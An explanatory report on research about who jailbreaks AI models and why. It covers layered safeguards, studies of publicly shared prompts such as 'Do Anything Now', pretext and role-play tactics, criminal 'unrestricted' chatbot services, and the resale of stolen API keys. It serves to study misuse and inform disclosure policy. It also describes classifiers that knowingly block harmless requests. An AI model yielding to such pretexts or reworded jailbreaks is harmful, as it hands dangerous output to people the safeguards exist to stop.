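# Evidence on who jailbreaks AI models and why

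## What is a jailbreak, and what evidence shows who uses one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks are a few lines of role-play that anyone could type, while others are strings of text that only a computer search would find. Hobbyists trade them in public, criminals ask for them on hacking forums, and professional testers look for them so that AI companies can fix the weaknesses. Whether a researcher should publish a new jailbreak depends partly on who else would use it. There is a fair amount of evidence on who uses jailbreaks, but each kind misses some users.

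### How companies guard a model

Safeguards are the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful output from a model. Anthropic lists four layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers for its model GPT-6 Astra.

In safety training, the company shows the model examples of requests it should decline, and the model learns to refuse similar ones. It learns a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so odd phrasing can get round it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, explains that training only approximates the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. On OpenAI's own set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier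 GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about one attempt in twelve is still left for the other layers to catch.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to let through only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" causes needless refusals for ordinary users. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a model with less biological capability, so the conversation can continue.

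Companies use account checks to decide which functions each user can access. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers first, and the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. These checks depend on what a company knows about its customers, and it may know little. When a US export order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

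Monitoring works after the fact. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was, and the company bans the accounts.

A jailbreak gets past the model's trained refusals and any classifiers the company runs. It does not bypass account checks, so a user whose jailbreak works may still lose the account once an investigator looks at the records.

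### What the word leaves out

In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, whereas in a prompt injection somebody else plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for the user, who is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports Astra's resistance to each separately. However, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, also use "prompt injection" for cases where users talk a company's chatbot into giving away data or free services, which is closer to a jailbreak.

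Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and alter it. An uncensored model is one that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests, so its users don't need a jailbreak. When they run it on their own computers, the company's classifiers, account checks and monitoring don't apply either. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a paper on uncensored models, cites an earlier study of 212 malicious AI applications, which found that some of them used uncensored models.

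Stolen access means using a model through someone else's account or API key, the credential that lets software call a model. It gets around account checks and directs suspicion at the wrong customer, but it doesn't change what the model refuses to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole a target's API keys and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

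A user who asks plainly and gets an answer has not jailbroken the model, and some misuse needs no jailbreak because the requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and had it extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Many office workers ask for the same things for legitimate reasons. Security requests are harder to judge because penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, ask for much of what criminals ask for. Anthropic observes that the two can be told apart only by context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A user who invents that context is using a pretext, a false story that makes a harmful request look legitimate, and this counts as a jailbreak.

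### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity. The best-known universal jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", dates from the first months of ChatGPT. It was a block of text that users could add to almost any forbidden question, and CNAS notes that it worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. Anthropic also distinguishes a milder case, in which the user gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution.

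Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so the practical question is how much effort a jailbreak takes. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although they did find narrower ones. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

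Those were experts with time and good tools. Much academic work also relies on optimisation-based attacks, in which an algorithm searches for text that overcomes a model's refusal. Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory jailbreaks are a poor guide to what criminals do. They compare them to Rowhammer, a sophisticated attack on computer memory that researchers know well but that is rarely used in real cybercrime. An ordinary criminal may be unable to do what a well-equipped laboratory can, or may find it more trouble than using an old script that already works. The comparison does not settle the matter, because a technique that took experts months to find may take very little skill to copy.

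### Why disclosure turns on the attackers

When someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer learns what to repair, other developers learn what to test for, and governments learn more about how well safeguards hold. Anyone who wants to misuse the model also learns the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that bad actors could use a powerful jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer patches it. They object just as firmly to the confidentiality terms in developers' reward programmes, which can keep a flaw from the public and from governments even after a fix. They favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after a fix or a set delay.

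Software security has had such a system for decades. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, though Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build their tools from public reports. Whether this is also true of jailbreaks depends partly on how fast a developer can repair a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but they report that Google says such repairs take long-term effort.

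The harm from publishing a jailbreak also depends on who the attackers are, what they already know and what else they could use. Someone who could have found the jailbreak unaided saves some time. Someone who has an uncensored model that does the job gains nothing, and neither does someone who lacks the skill or materials to act on the answers. The damage comes from people who want to do harm, could not have found the technique themselves, can use it before a fix arrives and have no substitute as good. Their gain is called uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the other means available. People arguing about disclosure often assume they know how many such attackers there are, but that is a question of fact.

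### What each kind of evidence can show

Jailbreak prompts that people post publicly are the easiest evidence to collect. Collections of these prompts show which techniques circulate and how they change as developers respond, but not whether anyone used a prompt to do harm. They also leave out people who keep a working jailbreak private so that it won't be patched. Chat logs released by companies or research projects are closer to evidence of actual use because they include the user's request as well as the jailbreak. However, people who know that researchers may read their conversations have good reason not to discuss criminal plans in them.

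Researchers can get closer to people with criminal aims by studying underground forums and markets. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and messages and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained AI-related terms. They read about 3,200 of these threads closely and later extended the study to July 2026. Material like this shows what people ask for, sell and complain about. The study covers the low-level underground and excludes organised crime groups and state hackers.

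Hughes and colleagues also concede that the more effective users may have no reason to post. They reply that a forum member with a repeatable method would win status and customers by showing it off, so large gains should have left more traces. This argument is persuasive for sellers and people who care about their standing, but weaker for a small group that works in private and has nothing to sell.

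The way researchers choose threads can also skew their results. Hughes and colleagues had a language model select threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking, but this sample gave a misleading picture of the forums. Random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common. Searching for threads about jailbreaks could mislead researchers in the same way.

AI companies hold users' prompts, so they can see evidence that outsiders can't. Security researchers call a person or group that plans or carries out malicious activity a threat actor. A threat report is a company's published account of malicious users it found and banned, so it covers only users the company caught and chose to include.

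Company records overrepresent careless malicious users because they are easier to catch. Suppose a company has 100 careless malicious users and 100 careful ones, and catches 50 of the careless and 5 of the careful. Its records will show ten careless users for every careful one, although the real numbers are equal. Published cases include this kind of carelessness. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report left a server address and several credentials exposed, and accounts in the influence operation that OpenAI described used ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security concerns. Careless users can still be skilled, however, and companies also catch some skilled users. Anthropic caught an operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. A single company may also see only part of an operation, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of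 AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages. Trends are hard to interpret because better detection changes the record even if the users stay the same.

Threat reports can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because the cases are not a representative sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious hacking, chosen because their records held enough detail to classify. By comparison, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone, for violations of every kind, including use from unsupported regions. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. This is a reasonable choice, since a new method is more useful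 to other defenders than another routine scam. But a company also has a reputation to protect, and every case in that report ends with Anthropic disrupting the activity.

Security vendors, which sell protection against hackers, also publish reports, but they have a commercial interest in causing alarm. Hughes and colleagues point to clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and note that vendors and AI companies generally keep the underlying data private. A vendor's analysis of a particular piece of malware deserves more trust than its claim about a trend, because rivals can check the analysis.

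Honeypots and incident forensics start with the attack itself. A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders leave exposed to record whoever attacks it, while forensics reconstructs a real break-in from traces on the victim's machines. Both can detect attackers whom no AI company noticed, including users of uncensored models. But honeypots mostly attract attackers who scan the internet indiscriminately, and neither method usually recovers the conversation with the model. An investigator may therefore suspect that AI wrote the code without learning whether the model first refused. Evidence from AI companies and outside investigators sometimes overlaps. For example, Anthropic found the suspected Russian operator using hotel WiFi to deliver malware, a method that Microsoft's investigators had described in July 2026.

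Interviews and court records give the most direct evidence of motive. A prosecution can reveal whole conversations and test them in court, but only for people the police identified and charged, and often long after the event. Interviews can reach people who were never prosecuted, but they rely on memory and candour. Much of the interview research on AI and crime has questioned police and other experts instead of offenders, so it too misses crimes that go undetected. Testimony from inside armed groups is rarer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Such testimony is evidence of intent, but a former fighter may not be able to judge whether a model's answers would have brought them any closer to a weapon.

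## Who writes and shares jailbreaks in public, and why?

People who post their jailbreaks openly are easier to study than any other group of users. Most of them post only one prompt, while a few keep refining theirs for months. Many more people copy these prompts, or argue with a chatbot that has just refused them. As far as anyone can tell, their usual reasons are curiosity, fun, sex and wanting an answer, but it's rarely possible to tell from a prompt what its user wants.

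### The first large count

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the jailbreaks that ordinary users share. Between December 2022 and December 2023, the researchers collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats), three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly relying on users' own labels but also counting prompts from places devoted to jailbreaking. They deliberately searched places where people trade prompts, so this percentage does not measure how common jailbreaking is.

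Some of the labels may be inaccurate. Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts for Shen and colleagues and agreed almost perfectly with one another. However, when Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the data in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, they judged the labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand.

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing, and they note that comments under a post were often about whether the prompt worked. Another 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each, or about 250 in total, so 3.5% of the accounts may have supplied nearly a fifth of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models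 came out. However, someone who used a different name on each platform could look like several occasional posters.

Shen and colleagues also compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks and grouped similar ones into 131 clusters. They call these clusters "communities", but they are groups of texts, not people. About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters lasted 42 days on average, and their prompts were shared by an average of two accounts. The eleven larger clusters averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. The earliest and most widespread of them contained "Do Anything Now" and its close variants. The researchers suggest that people spread and modify prompts that prove effective, while other prompts soon vanish.

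New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster, whose prompts pushed the model towards unethical answers, took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments explicitly asking others not to share these prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The 23-day average therefore covers only prompts that reached the websites.

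### What has changed since 2023

Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks in the study came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% came from the websites. Some website users began to offer a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service. The original "Do Anything Now" cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, is no longer maintained.

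*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study that collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, Twitter, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 42.9% of them and Reddit 31.3%. The researchers describe the Discord prompts as first seen there, but they took a single snapshot and did not track how prompts spread, so some may have appeared elsewhere earlier. They also left out the prompt-sharing websites that had dominated in late 2023, so their figures can't show whether people moved back to Discord.

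The prompts appear to be much less effective than they used to be. Shen and colleagues tried 55 jailbreaks from the larger clusters on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using questions on topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. The model answered 69% of the time on average with a jailbreak and 41% without one. The best prompt worked almost every time. After an update in November 2023, most of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But the update was easy to get around. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

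Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each of their 198 prompts in 71 ways and tested the rewrites on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the tests produced harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of tests. Emotional manipulation worked in 4.9% of the tests that used it, a higher rate than for any technical disguise.

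The 2.0% success rate is only a rough guide to how often real users succeed. It averages over many rewritings that no real user would have chosen, and another 45% of the tests ended in partial or ambiguous answers. The same paper reports success rates of 11% and 17% in an analysis of 22,152 tests. Users can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse a similar one, and because people learn from their failures. All nine models are now well behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these rates are weak evidence of what a public prompt can do today.

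### Are users' jailbreaks becoming more complex?

Universal jailbreaks changed during 2023, but slowly enough for a detector to keep up through automatic updates. Piet and colleagues tested how well a detector trained on old jailbreaks catches newer ones, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. When they trained the detector only on the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A version retrained every week on its own guesses, without new human labels, missed only 0.3%.

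The researchers reconstructed part of this dataset from archived pages of JailbreakChat, drawing jailbreaks at random for each day and giving more weight to those with more votes. This part therefore reflects which jailbreaks were popular on one website, not how often people used them. The researchers also left out optimisation-based attacks, assuming that these are rarer, cost more and require expertise. That assumption may well be right, but it isn't one of the study's findings.

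For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including two from hacking events where people tested chatbots. They measured the complexity of a sample of about 104,000 conversations, using features such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a computer could compress the text. Jailbreaks barely differed from normal conversations. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, the largest being in length. Users' messages also stayed about as complex over time, although chatbots gave fewer toxic replies after June 2023. The researchers conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and worry that academics might supply the more advanced jailbreaks that users don't invent.

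This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because of how the study defines a jailbreak. The researchers treated a conversation as a jailbreak if software rated the user's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended, because intent is hard to measure at this scale. This definition includes users who merely swear at a chatbot but excludes those who use a polite pretext to get help with hacking. Mixing jailbreakers with other users could hide a real difference between them. Shen and colleagues, who studied only prompts labelled as jailbreaks, found that these were about 1.5 times as long as other prompts and grew longer during 2023, with peaks in months when OpenAI released updated models.

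Measures of text can also miss ingenuity, since a new trick may fit into one plain sentence. The jailbreaks people shared in 2023 seem to have evolved slowly, but this does not mean users have reached the limit of what they can devise.

### How much chat traffic consists of jailbreak attempts?

Creo and colleagues classified 110,229 of 2.2 million conversations, about 5%, as jailbreak attempts. Given their definition, this figure actually measures the share of conversations with a toxic user.

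*WildChat* (2024) describes about a million conversations with ChatGPT, which researchers recorded by offering free access through a public web page. They searched for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts and counted 9,845 uses, or roughly one for every hundred conversations. Many were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The count leaves out less common jailbreaks and any that users wrote themselves, so the true number in this collection must be higher.

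However, the page's visitors were not typical users. They did not need an account, and people had shared the link on several Reddit forums. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in chat logs, warns that anonymous public services usually attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. So neither the 5% nor the 1% shows how common jailbreak attempts are in ordinary traffic. AI companies could measure this from their own records, though they would still have to decide what counts as an attempt.

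In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. About a quarter (231) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused. Only 351 had ever noticed a refusal, so about two thirds of those who noticed one tried to get round it.

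Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking so broadly that simply asking again in different words could count. Their survey question was whether people had tried it, not whether it had worked. Even so, so many ordinary users reported trying that it is hard to treat an attempted jailbreak as a sign of bad intent.

### Curiosity, sport and status

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) give the fullest account of motive in *Summon a demon and bind it*. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included senior scientists, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

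Most of them attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. Some described wondering in passing what the model would do, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Apart from professional testers, most estimated that a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

Some participants treated jailbreaking as a game with a set goal, such as getting a recipe for methamphetamine or ideas for crimes. One participant had challenged friends and family to play. In a chat log, requests made for this game would look much like a criminal's.

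Attention was part of the appeal. Many participants mentioned the credit they got for adding something new to the discussion, and one had reached about 100,000 people by posting a comic song rewritten by ChatGPT. Another hoped to get a job offer. Some already had jobs testing models for a company or researching security or language technology. Participants borrowed freely from one another but were careful about credit for ideas. Even professional testers looked to Twitter for techniques when building their own tools.

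Many participants also said they were worried about what AI might do, and for some this was a reason to publish. One wanted to show OpenAI's chief executive, and everybody else, that the company's controls would fail against a clever opponent. A private report to the company would not have convinced the public.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they rely on what participants said about themselves and concede that people were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. They also chose to study people who shared their work openly, which would exclude most criminals. The interviews are good evidence that harmless motives are real and strong, but only weak evidence that malicious ones are rare. The participants also came from a very small scene. One guessed that it had about a dozen active people on Twitter, whereas a Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks later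 gained 12,800 members in six months.

Grosse and Ebert found a similar mixture of motives among ordinary users. In their survey, 129 people said they wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 were looking for specific information. People could give more than one reason. The last reason is the hardest to interpret, since it could cover both a medical question and a plan to commit fraud. Although the survey was anonymous, someone with a criminal purpose could easily have chosen this answer without saying more.

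### Sexual role-play

*WildChat* counts the uses of seven jailbreak prompts, and the three with openly sexual names account for about two thirds of the total. The most common of the three appeared 3,903 times but had 211 users, or about 18 uses each. "Do Anything Now" had 531 users, who used it about four times each. This suggests that many people tried the famous jailbreak a few times, while a smaller group came back repeatedly for sexual writing. More generally, of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were classed as sexual.

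The sexual prompts also seemed to work far better, with success rates of 62% to 68% against 16% for "Do Anything Now". Some of this gap may come from how the researchers measured success. They counted a success when software flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic, and such software recognises explicit writing more easily than a calm answer to a question about tax evasion. The count may therefore have missed some cases where "Do Anything Now" users got what they wanted.

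Role-play and jailbreaking go together partly because their prompts are similar. When Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A user writing fiction with a chatbot may therefore end up writing a jailbreak without planning to, and a user who wants forbidden content can present the request as fiction.

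Some users seem to care more about how the chatbot reacts than about getting any particular content from it. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) built 609 test prompts from conversations that members of a Korean forum had posted. The conversations were with a social chatbot designed to be talked to like a friend, and in them users tested it, made sexual advances to it and tried to "tame" it. Because the users chose which conversations to show off, the posts reveal more about motive than a bare prompt would, but they leave out whatever the users preferred to keep private.

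### Refusals, censorship and suspected bots

Some people turn to jailbreaks because they think the model was wrong to refuse them. Two people in Grosse and Ebert's survey volunteered such reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Two comments are too few to tell how common this motive is, but it is plausible. Companies such as Anthropic knowingly block some harmless requests as a precaution, which gives the people who made them a reason to try again.

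There is less evidence that people jailbreak models because they object to censorship. Inie and colleagues used the labels "censorship" and "unwanted safety" when they first labelled passages in their interviews, but their final account of motives includes neither. The wording of the prompts is also weak evidence. "Do Anything Now" is meant to make the model comply, so someone with no opinion about censorship would copy it, even though its description of a character who has broken free of OpenAI's rules might read like a protest.

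More recently, people have used jailbreaks on bots run by others. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes social media users replying to suspected automated accounts with instructions meant to expose them. The paper reproduces a widely shared screenshot in which such a reply appears to unmask an account spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine, although nobody has verified the screenshot. These users want proof that the account is a machine and care little about what it says in response.

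### Can public evidence reveal malice?

Malicious intent is hard to find in shared prompts because a universal jailbreak usually circulates with a blank where each user inserts a request. In studies of these prompts, researchers often supply the harmful requests themselves. Piet and colleagues had to add them to the jailbreaks that lacked them, and Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the forbidden questions for their tests.

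Chat logs show what people asked for, but a question about making drugs could come from a dealer, a novelist or somebody playing one of the games that Inie and colleagues heard about. Secrecy is ambiguous too. The Discord users who asked others not to spread their prompts may have had something to hide, or may have been hobbyists who did not want OpenAI to patch a favourite trick.

We also can't infer why people use jailbreaks from why others write them. Someone who writes a jailbreak for fun and posts it cannot control who copies it, and the *WildChat* logs show that people copy prompts word for word.

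Gasmi and colleagues scored the risk of their 198 prompts from 0 to 100, using estimates of potential harm, sophistication and popularity. None scored above 66, the threshold for high risk. The researchers infer that the most dangerous techniques probably stay in private research, criminal forums or state programmes. This is plausible, but they did not look in any of those places, because they collected prompts only from public, English-language sources.

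## Is there a criminal market for jailbreaks?

People sell jailbreaks to criminals, usually packaged as an "unrestricted" chatbot. Some of these products worked and some were frauds. Several were commercial models that the buyer could have used without the seller. Today, the more active trade is in access to ordinary models through stolen or shared accounts, and many of its customers may not want a jailbreak.

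### What sellers offer

The simplest product is a prompt that the buyer pastes into an ordinary chatbot. With an "unrestricted" chatbot, the buyer doesn't need to paste in a prompt. The seller may run it on an uncensored model, or connect it to a commercial model and add a jailbreak prompt to whatever the buyer types, and the buyer often can't tell which.

Other sellers offer accounts or API keys for commercial models that are stolen or shared among many customers. Buyers still have to deal with the model's refusals.

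A few sellers offer the output itself. In 2023, a member of one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied was charging $1 for a fake nude image, or $75 for 90. Customers didn't need an account or a jailbreak.

### The first malicious chatbots

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the study of 212 malicious AI applications that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites, gives the most detailed picture of the early trade. "Malla" is the researchers' short name for a malicious application built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised such applications, promoting 14 services from 11 sellers. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August.

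The other 198 applications were free and came from Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where anyone can post a chatbot built on an existing model. The researchers searched these sites by keyword, kept chatbots whose descriptions a text filter flagged as suspicious, and asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries.

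This test shows what a chatbot could do, but not why somebody made it. A chatbot meant for sexual role-play would pass if its jailbreak also let it write malicious code. The usage figures are similarly limited because they don't show what anyone asked the chatbots for. The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues find this alarming.

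The 14 paid services are better evidence of a criminal market. The researchers tried to obtain all of them and got nine: they bought seven and received two as free samples. The table lists the 2023 asking prices of eleven services and what the researchers found when they investigated them.

| Service | Asking price | What Lin and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens each | Jailbreak prompts |
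| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Uncertain, but its network traffic named GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Apparently an uncensored open-weight model |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Access never arrived after payment |
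| WormGPT | €109 a month | Access never arrived after payment |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Access never arrived after payment |

The researchers paid for ten services, and three sellers sent them nothing. Ten purchases are too few to estimate the fraud rate reliably, and some sellers may have suspected that the buyers were researchers. One seller turned them away after they asked how well the product worked. However, other people complained on forums that they too had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and users described FraudGPT and two other services as scams.

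WormGPT was the most famous of these products, and the researchers traced payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments totalling $28,325. That is a good income for one seller, but it came from at most 84 customers, some of whom may have got nothing in return.

Of the products that worked, two wrote malicious code that ran and that common antivirus scanners missed, but most did poorly at building phishing websites. Lin and colleagues point out that even the most expensive service cost half as much as a conventional computer worm on sale for $399. This comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because the worm is a finished product, while whoever rents a chatbot still has to get it to produce working malware.

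Most of the services also depended on companies that could cut them off. By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two when their websites shut down. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so counting advertisements would have greatly overstated what a criminal could buy.

### WormGPT's successors

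Hughes and colleagues report that new chatbots with similar claims kept appearing on most of the major cybercrime forums until late 2024. The apparent developers of one of the most publicised products soon left the market. In a 2024 post, they called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", said that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak, and blamed the media for exaggerating its importance. They had a reason to play down the product because it had brought them unwelcome attention, but their description fits what Lin and colleagues found inside similar services.

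A more recent example is Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built, private AI system that ran on their own hardware and could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, combined with open-source software. Google counts Xanthorox among services that rely on jailbroken commercial models, and shut down the accounts and projects behind it.

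Google's investigators conclude that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones instead. Google benefits when customers believe that its models are better than anything criminals can build. But it could see the Xanthorox accounts on its own systems, so its evidence about this product is much stronger than an outsider's guess. The difference matters to buyers because a private model would keep their prompts away from AI companies, whereas Xanthorox sent at least some of them to Google.

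Researchers at Bitsight, a security vendor, studied jailbreak activity on forums, Telegram channels, code-sharing sites, direct messages and marketplaces from July 2025 to July 2026. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes much of the earlier activity as noisy, unverified and often ineffective. This admission is more convincing from a vendor than a warning would have been. Old prompts still circulate, and the researchers found a forum post that had been advertising a free jailbreak since 2023.

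Stevens also reports that users have moved from fixed prompts to software that tries a request on several models and retries after a refusal. If so, the product is becoming a tool that needs maintenance, and such a tool is easier to charge for than a block of text. But Stevens gives no counts of sellers, buyers or sales, so it is hard to tell how many people this describes.

### Do forum members use what they buy?

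Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in criminal chatbots, but most of it was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. People excitedly reported that a chatbot was willing to discuss crime, though the conversations they posted were mostly very general. Many reviewers said the tools weren't particularly useful, or that they produced working code only with a lot of expert help. The researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them.

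Forum members also discussed WormGPT less than its fame suggests, and it never came up in more than about 25 threads at a time. Discussion of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, and members have turned to jailbreaking mainstream models themselves. Hughes and colleagues also cite a study of 160 forum threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, who found the same preference for mainstream tools and very little successful use of custom-made criminal ones.

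Jailbreaking mainstream models has become harder. After late 2024, forum members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some switched to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because no company can update a model once someone has downloaded it. But these models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods were becoming more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards make misuse harder even when people can get round them.

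Fraudsters seem to talk about AI mainly while they are preparing. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts discussion of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, by stage of the crime. Of more than 1,000 references to AI, only eight concern carrying out a fraud or getting the money out. Most concern building skills and tools beforehand, where AI has become so routine that posts about it attract no more attention than others. The researchers conclude that their findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, the count of eight would also be low if members rarely discussed the later stages of fraud at all.

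None of these studies measures what share of offers are scams. The best evidence is the three failed purchases in 2023 and forum members' complaints. A high rate of fraud would not be surprising, because an "unrestricted" chatbot is easy to fake and a buyer cheated on a criminal forum can't go to the police. Forum data also leave out private sales.

### How stolen access changes hands

A stolen API key often passes through several people before anyone uses it. The theft is usually possible because a legitimate customer exposed the key by mistake. Anthropic reports that companies leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and that thieves constantly search these places. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for credentials of all kinds.

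Other thieves use malware to take keys from people's computers, or break into software that stores keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers regularly collect keys from two open-source platforms that are popular with people living under national censorship. In March 2026 criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to AI models. One such break-in can expose many companies' keys.

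A thief can use a stolen key or sell it. Anthropic describes brokers who buy stolen keys and supply them to resellers, who offer the public cheap access. The reseller's system sends customers' requests through one stolen key until it reaches its spending limit or stops working, then switches to another. The key's owner pays for the usage. Stolen keys are also valuable as cover, and a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on them.

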